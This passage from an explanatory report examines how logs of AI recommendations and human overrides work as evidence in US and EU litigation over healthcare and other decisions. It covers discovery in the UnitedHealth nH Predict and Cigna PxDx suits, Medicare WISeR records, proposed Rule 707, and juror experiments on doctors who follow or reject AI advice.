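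This distinction lets a hospital keep the log as an ordinary record and protect the reviewers' opinions about it, so they can review overrides candidly without hiding what happened to a particular patient. Override statistics are harder to classify. A dashboard that managers use every day looks like an ordinary business record, but a table prepared only for the safety organization may be privileged, even if it has the same numbers.

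A vendor may argue that its code, training data or alert thresholds are trade secrets. Federal courts do not recognize an absolute privilege for trade secrets, but a judge can restrict the information to lawyers and experts, or refuse access if the secret is valuable and the other side has little need for it. The trade secret argument is weak for the output as displayed, because the vendor has already shown it to the hospital's staff.

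### Preserving data and penalties for losing it

Once an institution can reasonably expect a lawsuit, it must keep relevant data, including data it would normally delete. Suppose a hospital deletes its detailed alert log after 30 days, as the Department of Veterans Affairs does. If a patient's lawyer writes on day 20 that the patient plans to sue over a dismissed alert, the hospital has ten days to suspend deletion of that patient's data.

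If data is lost anyway, federal judges apply Rule 37(e), which involves up to five questions:

1. Should the party have kept the data because it was in or could foresee a lawsuit?
2. Did it lose the data because it failed to take reasonable steps?
3. Is the data impossible to restore or replace from another source?
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge can order measures to repair the harm, such as letting the jury hear evidence about the loss.
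5. Did the party intend to deprive the other side of the data? If so, the judge can tell the jury to presume that the data was unfavorable, or decide the whole case against that party.

A judge who finds intent does not have to find harm separately. The severe penalties require intent, so a hospital that carelessly let a log expire would usually face the milder penalties in federal court. State rules differ, and New York courts, for example, can penalize negligent destruction too.

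### The argument for storing less

Because patients can demand logs, a hospital's lawyers might advise it to store less. They could argue that a log of dismissed alerts mostly helps plaintiffs, and that the hospital can lawfully delete it on a regular schedule if no law requires keeping it and no lawsuit is anticipated.

The argument is partly right, because a patient has a harder time proving that a doctor ignored an alert if the log is gone. But the hospital has to choose its policy before it knows which cases will arise, and the log might instead show that the alert never appeared, or that the doctor ordered blood cultures two minutes after dismissing it. Suppose that in 20 future claims about alerts, the log would help the patient in 12 and the hospital in eight. If the hospital deletes every log, it loses its best evidence in those eight cases. It also may not win the other 12, because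 the patient could still find evidence of the alert in the chart, the vendor's files or a nurse's testimony.

With different numbers, deleting logs could still save a hospital money. But if nearly all its logs would help patients who sue, the hospital probably has a safety problem, and it needs the logs to find the cause. Deleting them would also shift the cost of its mistakes onto the patients it had harmed.

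Missing data can prolong a case too. The institutions in *Harms* said that their audit trails were gone. Three years after the 2023 appeal went in their favor, they were still contesting demands for information about those trails. A log with little detail does not necessarily protect a doctor either. *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* (2018) warns that a plaintiff's lawyer can present an unexplained override as negligence.

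For audio recordings and unused drafts, the argument for storing less is stronger, because of the privacy concerns described earlier.

### The suit over UnitedHealth's nH Predict

The longest-running dispute over these issues concerns nH Predict, a tool that predicts, among other things, how long a patient will need to stay in a skilled nursing facility. In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, a US insurer, and its subsidiary naviHealth. They allege that the companies used the tool in place of doctors to end coverage for patients in private Medicare plans. The surviving claims are for breach of contract and rest on UnitedHealth's plan documents, which said that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions.

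UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) denies this. According to the company, about 2,000 care coordinators work with patients and facilities, and they use nH Predict to plan for discharge and to help choose dates for reviewing a patient's case. They can approve coverage but not deny it. The company says only the roughly 122 physicians who serve as medical directors can deny coverage, and that they do not rely on the tool.

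UnitedHealth first asked the court to split discovery into two stages, beginning with whether the tool had replaced physicians. The court refused in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Amend Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2025). The plaintiffs then asked for more documents, and in March 2026 Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins granted part of their request:

| Item | Position after the March 2026 order |
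|---|---|
| Output as shown | UnitedHealth had already agreed to provide template nH Predict reports, and had agreed or offered to provide a sample of patients' administrative records |
| Override log | Not mentioned |
| Override statistics | Not mentioned, but UnitedHealth must identify the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 patients |
| The model | UnitedHealth must produce documents on its design, goals and use, but not its data, rules, source code or underlying medical guidelines |

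The judge denied the plaintiffs access to the source code because she was not persuaded that it was relevant to a contract claim. She did not rely on trade secrecy. The plaintiffs need to know whether the tool made the decisions, and they could prove that it did without knowing how it calculated its estimates.

The order gives the plaintiffs material about the pressure on staff. UnitedHealth must produce documents on the performance reviews, pay and discipline of the relevant care coordinators and medical directors back to November 2017, before it began using nH Predict. It must also produce its internal AI Review Board's documents about the tool and identify everyone who trained staff to use it. Elkins reasoned that any change in incentives, denials or training after the tool arrived could be evidence of how the company used it. She cited a Senate investigation, which found that UnitedHealth's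 denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict.

A template report shows what kind of information staff received, but not what the tool predicted for a particular patient. To test the main allegation, the plaintiffs would want to compare each patient's predicted discharge date with the date coverage ended and the physician's stated reason. A close match would support their claim but not prove it, because an accurate tool would often predict the date a physician would have chosen independently. Cases in which the tool was clearly wrong would be more informative, because if coverage still ended on the predicted date, the physician probably relied on the prediction.

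The volume of documents has slowed the case. UnitedHealth searched the files of 16 people and some shared sources, and had nearly 38,000 documents to review after removing duplicates. By February it had produced more than 5,500. The March order gave it 21 days to produce the rest. Hilton (2026), in *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial docs*, reports a 30-day extension. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota allowed more time in May in its *Order Granting Defendants' Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time* (2026). Later that month, the court's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) reset the deadlines for discovery and for deciding whether the suit can proceed on behalf of all affected patients.

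### Medicare's WISeR records

People who have no lawsuit of their own can seek records under public-records laws. Under the federal Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), a requester does not have to show that a record is relevant to anything. But the act covers only agency records, which do not include everything in a contractor's files, and an agency can withhold trade secrets, confidential business information and private medical details.

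The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, used FOIA to ask the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for records on WISeR, Medicare's pilot of AI-assisted approvals. It requested CMS's contracts with the companies involved, any tests of their AI for accuracy or bias, and any audits. EFF sued in March 2026 after receiving none of these records.

The lawsuit produced records within six months. *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026) describes about 1,000 pages that CMS had released by September. Two companies denied more than 20,000 requests in the program's first three months, and one of them, Virtix, denied more than it approved. CMS says companies should respond within 72 hours, but one request went unanswered for 83 days. The companies earn money from denials unless the patient wins on appeal, and a low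 quality score reduces their payments by only 5–10%.

According to one document, Innovaccer, the company for Ohio, told CMS about a month before the launch that its software was not ready and that it would automatically approve every request until it was. Counting those approvals as agreement between a clinician and an AI would be a mistake, because possibly neither assessed the requests.

A second release, in October, contained letters that CMS had sent between January and March. Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear Care Cuts* reports that the agency confronted four of the six companies over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials.

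The September records revealed much less about the AI itself, and EFF says important questions about the companies' systems remain. CMS requires a human clinician to review every denial, but EFF's account of the records includes no comparison of the AI's recommendations with the clinicians' decisions. Without that comparison, nobody outside the program can tell how often the clinicians disagreed with the AI.

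The Texas approval rates mentioned earlier appear to offer such a comparison. PYMNTS's *Medicare Tests AI Prior Authorization in Six States* credits them to Washington Post Intelligence, a service of the newspaper. It reports that about 62% of requests are approved on first submission, and that the figure rises to 84% after review by physicians at Cohere Health, the company for Texas. The physicians may not have overruled the AI on all of the additional 22%, because the software may have passed some requests to them without recommending a denial, and some treating doctors may have supplied missing documents before the review.

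The Texas Medical Association's *WISeR Online Prior Auth Process for Original Medicare Shows Promise* reports Cohere's statement that most online submissions are approved in real time. This is consistent with the 62% figure but does not confirm it. Calculating an override rate would require the AI's recommendation on each request, the documents available at that point, and the physician's decision.

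### Withheld evidence under EU product liability law

People suing in many European countries have had narrower rights to an opponent's documents than people suing in the US. The EU's new Product Liability Directive will strengthen their position against makers of defective products. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after December 9, 2026.

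Suppose a patient claims that a sepsis model failed to warn about an infection and that she was injured as a result. The process would be roughly as follows:

1. The patient presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible.
2. The court orders the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, such as logs and test results. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can protect trade secrets.
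3. If the developer does not comply, the court presumes that the model was defective.
4. The developer can try to rebut the presumption. The patient generally still has to prove her injury and show that the defect caused it, although the directive eases this burden in some complex cases.

This gives a developer a reason to disclose even unfavorable logs, because withholding them could be worse. The effect on logs that no longer exist is less certain, because the duty covers evidence at the developer's disposal. National courts will have to decide how to treat a developer that deleted its logs before anyone complained. A developer can face claims for at least ten years after it sells a product, but the minimum retention period for AI logs is six months, so deleting logs early could also leave it without evidence to rebut a presumption.

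The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, and certain damage to property and data. A rejected loan applicant could not use it, because financial loss and discrimination do not qualify on their own. It applies mainly to manufacturers and others who supply the product, so if the model gave a correct warning and a nurse dismissed it, the patient would probably have to sue the hospital under ordinary national law.

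### Proposed US evidence Rule 707

A party that obtains an AI output may still have to persuade a judge to admit it as evidence. Under Federal Rule of Evidence 702, an expert who relies on AI must show that the method is reliable. It is less clear what applies when a non-expert presents the output. Jeffrey Bellin, a law professor, gives the example of a police officer testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. According to his abstract, reprinted in *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (Solum, 2026), no evidence rule squarely prevents such testimony.

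In August 2025 the federal judiciary published a proposed Rule 707, which would have applied the reliability standards for expert testimony to "machine-generated" evidence presented without an expert. According to the *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (Furman, 2026), most commenters thought "machine-generated" was too broad, and they disagreed on whether an expert should always be necessary. In May 2026 the committee decided not to move the rule forward. It drafted a narrower version covering only AI, under which a party would ordinarily need an expert to explain the system and would have to notify the other side. The committee planned to discuss this version with technology experts in the fall.

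The rule is not close to taking effect. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated in May that any version was more than three years away. By early November, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* described officials as "inching toward mothballing" the judiciary's AI rules project.

Even if the rule were adopted, it would probably not apply to many uses of an override log. A patient who presents a sepsis alert to prove that the doctor received a warning is not relying on the score's accuracy. If she instead presents a score of 90% to prove that she had sepsis at that moment, she is relying on it and would have to show that the model was reliable.

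The same would be true of a hospital that wanted to use a low score to defend a doctor who sent a patient home. The committee's draft notes tell judges to consider what records an AI system keeps, what it deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce or audit the output. A hospital that had kept only the score would have trouble answering those questions.

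## Whether the record shows who was responsible

Responsibility for a patient's injury depends on what the decision-maker knew, whether the AI output changed the decision, and who deserves blame. An ordinary log is reasonable evidence of what the decision-maker knew, because it can show which output appeared on the screen and when. It seldom shows whether the output changed the decision, because that depends on what the person would have decided without the AI. A log alone cannot settle who deserves blame, because that also depends on professional standards, workload and training.

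### Two radiologists with identical logs

Suppose a hospital uses an AI tool to check brain scans for bleeding. Two radiologists, Adams and Baker, each read a scan with a small bleed that the tool missed. Their logs are identical. The scan opened at 14:02 with the AI result "no bleeding detected", the last image appeared at 14:05, and the radiologist signed a normal report at 14:06.

Adams studied every image, saw no bleeding, and only then looked at the AI result. Baker looked at the result first, scrolled through the images while talking on the phone, and signed.

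| | Adams | Baker | What the log shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | Had the images and the AI result on the screen | The same | The display, but not whether anyone read it |
| Influence | None | The AI result made Baker less careful | Nothing |
| Blame | Depends on whether a competent radiologist would have seen the bleed | Careless, though the hospital may share the blame if it told staff to save time by relying on the tool | Who signed, and when |

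Baker's carelessness does not prove that the AI caused the missed diagnosis. Adams looked carefully at a similar bleed and missed it, so Baker might have missed this one even with a careful look. A log of the time spent on each image, or even of eye movements, could help show which radiologist looked carefully. But it would mean much closer surveillance, and people can stare at an image without thinking about it.

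To decide whether a doctor breached the duty of care, a court asks what a reasonable doctor would have done, and it needs evidence from outside the log to answer that. Agreeing with a tool that turns out to be wrong is not in itself a breach, nor is disagreeing with one that is more accurate on average.

### Estimating whether the AI changed a decision

Researchers can estimate an AI's influence across many decisions by having the same people decide with and without it. In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study of lung cancer detection, radiologists read chest X-rays both ways. Without AI, they missed 2.7% of abnormalities. When the AI wrongly reported no abnormality, they missed between 20.7% and 33.0%, depending on the experimental condition.

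At the lower of those two rates, radiologists who saw the wrong result would miss 207 of every 1,000 abnormalities, compared with 27 without AI. If a wrong result never helps anyone find an abnormality, the AI caused 180 of those 207 misses, or 87%, and 92% of the misses at the higher rate.

A court could use such a figure to judge whether the AI probably made the difference. But the figure would be the same for Adams and Baker, and would mislead the court in Adams's case. The figure also may not apply to ordinary practice. Even without AI, the radiologists reported an abnormality in 51.4% of normal X-rays, so the study may have made them unusually suspicious.

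Radiologists' own accounts suggest that AI influences them less. *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology* surveyed 65 radiologists about a tool that looks for bleeding in the brain. About half (33) said they trusted it when it agreed with their interpretation, but only two said they did when it conflicted with their initial impression. If these self-reports are accurate, logged agreement with the tool mostly reflects the radiologists' own reading. The pilot study gives some reason to doubt the self-reports, although the tools and tasks differed.

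### How people judge doctors who accept or reject AI advice

Jurors may infer blame from a record that someone agreed or disagreed with an AI recommendation, whatever the reason. Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer tested this in March 2020 with a nationally representative sample of US adults (*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, 2021). They analyzed answers from 1,356 people after excluding about a third of those who finished, mostly for failing comprehension checks.

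Each participant read one version of a story about a woman with ovarian cancer. An AI tool recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug (900 mg every three weeks) or a nonstandard one (4,500 mg). The doctor accepted or rejected the advice, and the treatment harmed the patient in every version. Participants then rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

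Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026), in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, repeated the study in 2023 and 2024 with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. They included doctors because German courts appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions often decide the case. Higher ratings mean that participants thought the decision more reasonable:

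| Dose the doctor gave | Had the AI recommended it? | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German doctors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Yes | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Standard | No | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard | Yes | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard | No | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

Comparing doctors who gave the same dose isolates the effect of the AI's advice. In 2020, US adults rated a doctor 1.22 points higher if the AI had recommended the dose, whether or not the dose was standard. By 2023 the difference had fallen to 0.42 points. Attitudes toward AI may have changed, but the newer study also worded the question differently. Among the German doctors, the AI's recommendation raised ratings by 0.24 points for a standard dose and 0.76 points for a nonstandard one. With so few doctors in the sample, the gap between those two figures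 could easily be due to chance.

Participants in both studies thought that following the AI's nonstandard advice was about as reasonable as rejecting it and giving the standard dose, or slightly more so. These findings don't support some legal scholars' prediction that following such advice would expose doctors to more liability.

The stories varied the AI's advice and the doctor's response, but not how carefully the doctor had considered the advice. A log that shows agreement might therefore protect Baker as much as Adams. A real trial could distinguish between them, because jurors, unlike the participants in these studies, would hear testimony and discuss it with each other.

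### Radiologists who miss what the AI found

A record of disagreement can hurt a doctor even if the mistake is the same. Garris (2025), in *Fault Lines*, describes an experiment led by Michael Bernstein of Brown University, in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors in two hypothetical lawsuits. In one case, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, the radiologist missed an abnormality in a patient's chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. The researchers randomly varied whether the radiologist had used AI, whether the AI had found the abnormality, and whether participants learned the AI's error rate. In the brain case, the results included:

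| What participants learned | Share who sided with the patient |
|---|---|
| The radiologist did not use AI | Just over 56% |
| The AI also missed the bleed | 50% |
| The AI also missed the bleed, and how often it makes this error | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Bernstein thinks people tend to assume AI is always right, and that knowing its error rate corrects this assumption. In an AJMC interview, *AI, Radiology Workflow, and Liability* (2026), he adds that people who knew the error rate were more sympathetic to a radiologist who had wrongly disagreed with the AI.

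The record of a single case usually leaves out the tool's error rate. Suppose a tool checks 1,000 scans, 50 of which show bleeding. It flags 45 of the 50 bleeds, but also 95 of the 950 normal scans, so 95 of its 140 flags (68%) are false alarms. A radiologist who dismisses a flag is therefore rejecting a kind of warning that is usually wrong, but the log produced in a lawsuit may contain only a flag that was right. By contrast, of the 860 scans that the tool marks as normal, only five (0.6%) contain a bleed. A hospital can give jurors this context if it measures both rates on its own patients and keeps the figures for each period.

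### Recording a first judgment before the AI result

Bernstein and colleagues then tested whether jurors are more lenient when a radiologist reads the scan before seeing the AI's result. In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed bleeding that an AI had correctly flagged on a scan. The patient then received a blood thinner and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan only after seeing the flag, and in the other, both before and after.

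Participants sided with the patient in 106 of 142 cases (74.7%) after a single reading and in 74 of 140 (52.9%) after two. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) notes that the second figure is close to the earlier result for a radiologist who used no AI. It is unknown whether reading twice would also help when the AI misses the abnormality.

The experiment doesn't show why the second reading helped. Participants may have given the radiologist credit for forming an independent view, or just for looking twice. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need to test a version in which the radiologist reads the scan twice after seeing the AI's result. Participants also had no reason to doubt that the first reading took place. In a real lawsuit, the patient could dispute it unless the software had saved and locked the radiologist's first answer before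 showing the AI's result.

A saved first answer is also the most direct evidence of influence:

| First view | AI result | Final report | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| No bleed | No bleed | No bleed | The radiologist reached this view independently, though the AI may have discouraged a second look |
| Bleed | No bleed | No bleed | The AI changed the radiologist's mind |
| No bleed | Bleed | Bleed | The AI changed the radiologist's mind |
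| No bleed | Bleed | No bleed | The radiologist kept the original view despite the AI |

Adams's record would match the first row. Baker would have had to either examine the scan without help or enter an answer without looking at it. A careless first answer would look the same as a careful one, so the saved answer is better evidence of whether the AI changed Baker's mind than of whether Baker was careful.

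*Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* describes a hospital where residents wrote preliminary reports overnight without access to the AI's results, and a senior radiologist checked each report the next morning with the results available. The preliminary report preserves the resident's independent view, but a change in the final report could have come from the AI or from the senior radiologist's own reading. To show which, the record would also need the senior radiologist's view from before they saw the AI's results.

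The main drawback of reading twice is the extra time, which Bernstein says each practice has to weigh against the lower legal risk. Some radiologists may also rush the first reading because they expect the AI to catch their mistakes. Others may avoid giving a definite answer, since a radiologist who first reported a bleed and then dropped it because of the AI would be hard to defend in court. Software could require a definite answer but couldn't ensure that it was sincere.

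Patients may also benefit. In Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, argues that radiologists now have strong incentives not to disagree with AI, and that this leads to unnecessary tests and anxiety for patients. If an earlier reading makes disagreement easier to defend, radiologists might order fewer of those tests, although the experiment did not measure this.

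### Written reasons and hindsight

Malpractice experts advise doctors to write down why they rejected a recommendation. Dean Sittig, the informatics professor, told Kusterbeck that the chart should show that the clinician saw the recommendation, thought about it and made a decision. If the decision turns out to be wrong, it is then "more of a judgment error than simple carelessness".

Lawyers quoted in *Did EP Override Safety Prompt for No Apparent Reason?* add that a doctor may have forgotten the reason for an override by the time a lawsuit is filed. All of this is expert opinion. No published experiment seems to have compared verdicts with and without a written reason.

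Doctors who follow this advice know that the note may protect them, which could affect what they write. "Overridden on clinical judgment" fits any case, so it reveals almost nothing. The research on drug alerts also found that override reasons are often inaccurate. The best safeguard is to ask for a fact that someone can check. If a radiologist writes "flagged area matches the old calcification on the 2027 scan", a reviewer can open that scan and look for the calcification, even though the radiologist may have written the note partly out of fear of a lawsuit.

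Hindsight is harder to correct because it affects the reader. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes the radiologist Leonard Berlin's observation that jurors who can see an abnormality themselves are hard to persuade to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. A stored AI mark could strengthen this effect by showing jurors exactly where to look.

One remedy is to have other radiologists read the disputed scan mixed in with ordinary ones. They would see the AI output as it originally appeared, but would not know the outcome or which scan was in dispute. If six out of ten missed the bleed, it would be hard to call the original radiologist careless. If none of them missed it, the patient's case would be much stronger. The hospital can run this test only if it kept the AI output as originally shown.

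### Cigna's claim reviews

Records that cover many decisions can shift responsibility from an individual to an institution. In 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on PxDx, a rule-based system at the US health insurer Cigna. PxDx compares each claim with a list of the tests and procedures that Cigna accepts for each diagnosis. According to former employees, it flagged mismatches, and company doctors then signed the denials in batches without opening patients' files. According to internal documents, doctors denied more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

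One of the claims was for a $350 vitamin D test. The patient, Nick van Terheyden, received a letter, signed by a Cigna medical director, saying the test was not medically necessary. Someone with only that letter would assume that the director had considered the case. But Cigna's monthly scorecards showed that the same director had denied about 121,000 claims in two months. At 1.2 seconds each, which is too short to read a file, those denials would take about 40 hours. If the figures are right, the people who designed the process bear much of the responsibility for how Cigna reviewed van Terheyden's claim.

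The timing data do not show that the denials were wrong. Alan Muney, a former Cigna executive who helped create PxDx, said it identified claims the company had a right to deny. Van Terheyden appealed, and an outside reviewer eventually found the test justified. But Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial, so appeals can't show how many other denials were mistakes.

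Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said PxDx speeds up payment for routine screenings, and it disputed the claim that doctors could reject claims without examining them. It also said the reviews do not deny care because they happen after treatment. InsuranceNewsNet's *California Judge gives Cigna a (partial) win in improper claim denial lawsuit* reports that the company later told a court the lawsuits rested on a misunderstanding of how PxDx works and when Cigna uses it.

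Customers sued Cigna in July 2023, and in March 2025 Judge Dale Drozd let part of the case continue. Under their health plans, a medical director had to decide whether care was medically necessary. According to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025), Drozd rejected Cigna's argument that an algorithm could decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". On this reasoning, a doctor's signature alone would not show that a doctor had made the decision.

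The absence of a record also affected the ruling. According to the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motion to Dismiss* (2025), a Cigna medical officer swore that every PxDx denial produces a separate letter and that there were no such letters for three of the six plaintiffs. The plaintiffs alleged that Cigna often concealed its use of PxDx but offered no evidence, so the judge relied on the officer's account of Cigna's own records and found that the system had not reviewed those three people's claims. As a result, the three could not pursue the allegations about the algorithm.

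The court has not decided whether Cigna broke the law. Cigna (2025) denies that its decisions on the plaintiffs' claims violated ERISA, the federal law on employee benefit plans. *Joint Stipulation* (2026) removed another plaintiff in August 2026, leaving two. According to *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), Cigna had by then produced nearly 2.1 million pages. The two sides proposed that written arguments on whether the suit can cover everyone affected finish in March 2027.

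### Immigration detention in New York

Data on many decisions had a similar role in *Velesaca v. Decker*, a 2020 lawsuit against US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). ICE used a rule-based tool to score the people it arrested on flight risk and danger to the public. Officers saw the result and decided whether to detain each person. The plaintiffs alleged that ICE's New York office had stopped making individual decisions and was detaining nearly everyone.

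The evidence included ICE data that the New York Civil Liberties Union obtained through a public-records request. From 2013 to June 2017, the office released about 47% of people the tool classed as low risk. From then until September 2019, it released about 3%. ICE denied having a no-release policy. In March 2020, a federal judge found that the plaintiffs would probably win and ordered the office to assess people individually while the case continued.

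No single file could have revealed this pattern, because an officer may have a good reason to detain one low-risk person. The statistics made it much less plausible that officers had independently found such reasons in almost every case. The people arrested after June 2017 may have been different from those arrested earlier. Comparing only people the tool classed as low risk reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

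An override rate would have been a poor substitute for these figures. In 2017, ICE changed the tool so that it could no longer recommend release. Before then, an officer who detained someone the tool had recommended releasing was overriding it. Afterwards, the same decision would not have counted as an override, so the rate could have fallen while the office became stricter.

### Blame that falls on the nearest person

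The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, even though they had little control over it. Blaming them protects the system and the organizations behind it, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

Logs can contribute to this problem because they record who took the last human action and when, but not who made the management decisions behind it. Giorgetti, Giorgetti and Boscolo-Berto (2025), in *Establishing new boundaries for medical liability*, imagine a clinic that introduces an accurate AI tool and has its doctors merely check the results. Because checking is quicker than a full assessment, the clinic also gives each doctor more patients. The doctors soon have time only to approve what the AI suggests. After a mistake, the log would show that a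 doctor had approved the result, but not that the clinic had made proper review nearly impossible.

Some experimental evidence suggests that blame moves this way. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), 199 US participants divided fault for harm involving generative AI among the victim, the organization that deployed the system, its user and the AI itself. About a third gave the AI some of the blame. The researchers then explained that an AI is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, and asked participants to divide the fault again. The AI's share often moved to the user and the victim. The shift to the user is consistent with Elish's idea, but her idea doesn't explain why some blame went to the victim.

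To counter this, an institution can store the circumstances of each decision along with the tool's output and the person's response: how many cases the person handled that day, how much time they had, how often the tool was wrong, and what their instructions were. Much of this information already exists in other systems, so the main task is to link it to the decision.

Treating the nearest person as blameless by default would also be a mistake. Baker was talking on the phone, and a busy hospital does not necessarily excuse that. Comparing the person's conduct with that of colleagues can help. If 19 of 20 nurses on a ward dismiss a sepsis alert within two seconds, the alert or the workload is probably at fault. If one nurse does so while the other 19 usually check the patient, that nurse's conduct needs explaining. Institutions can easily make this comparison, but a nurse accused of carelessness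 would need access to colleagues' logs.
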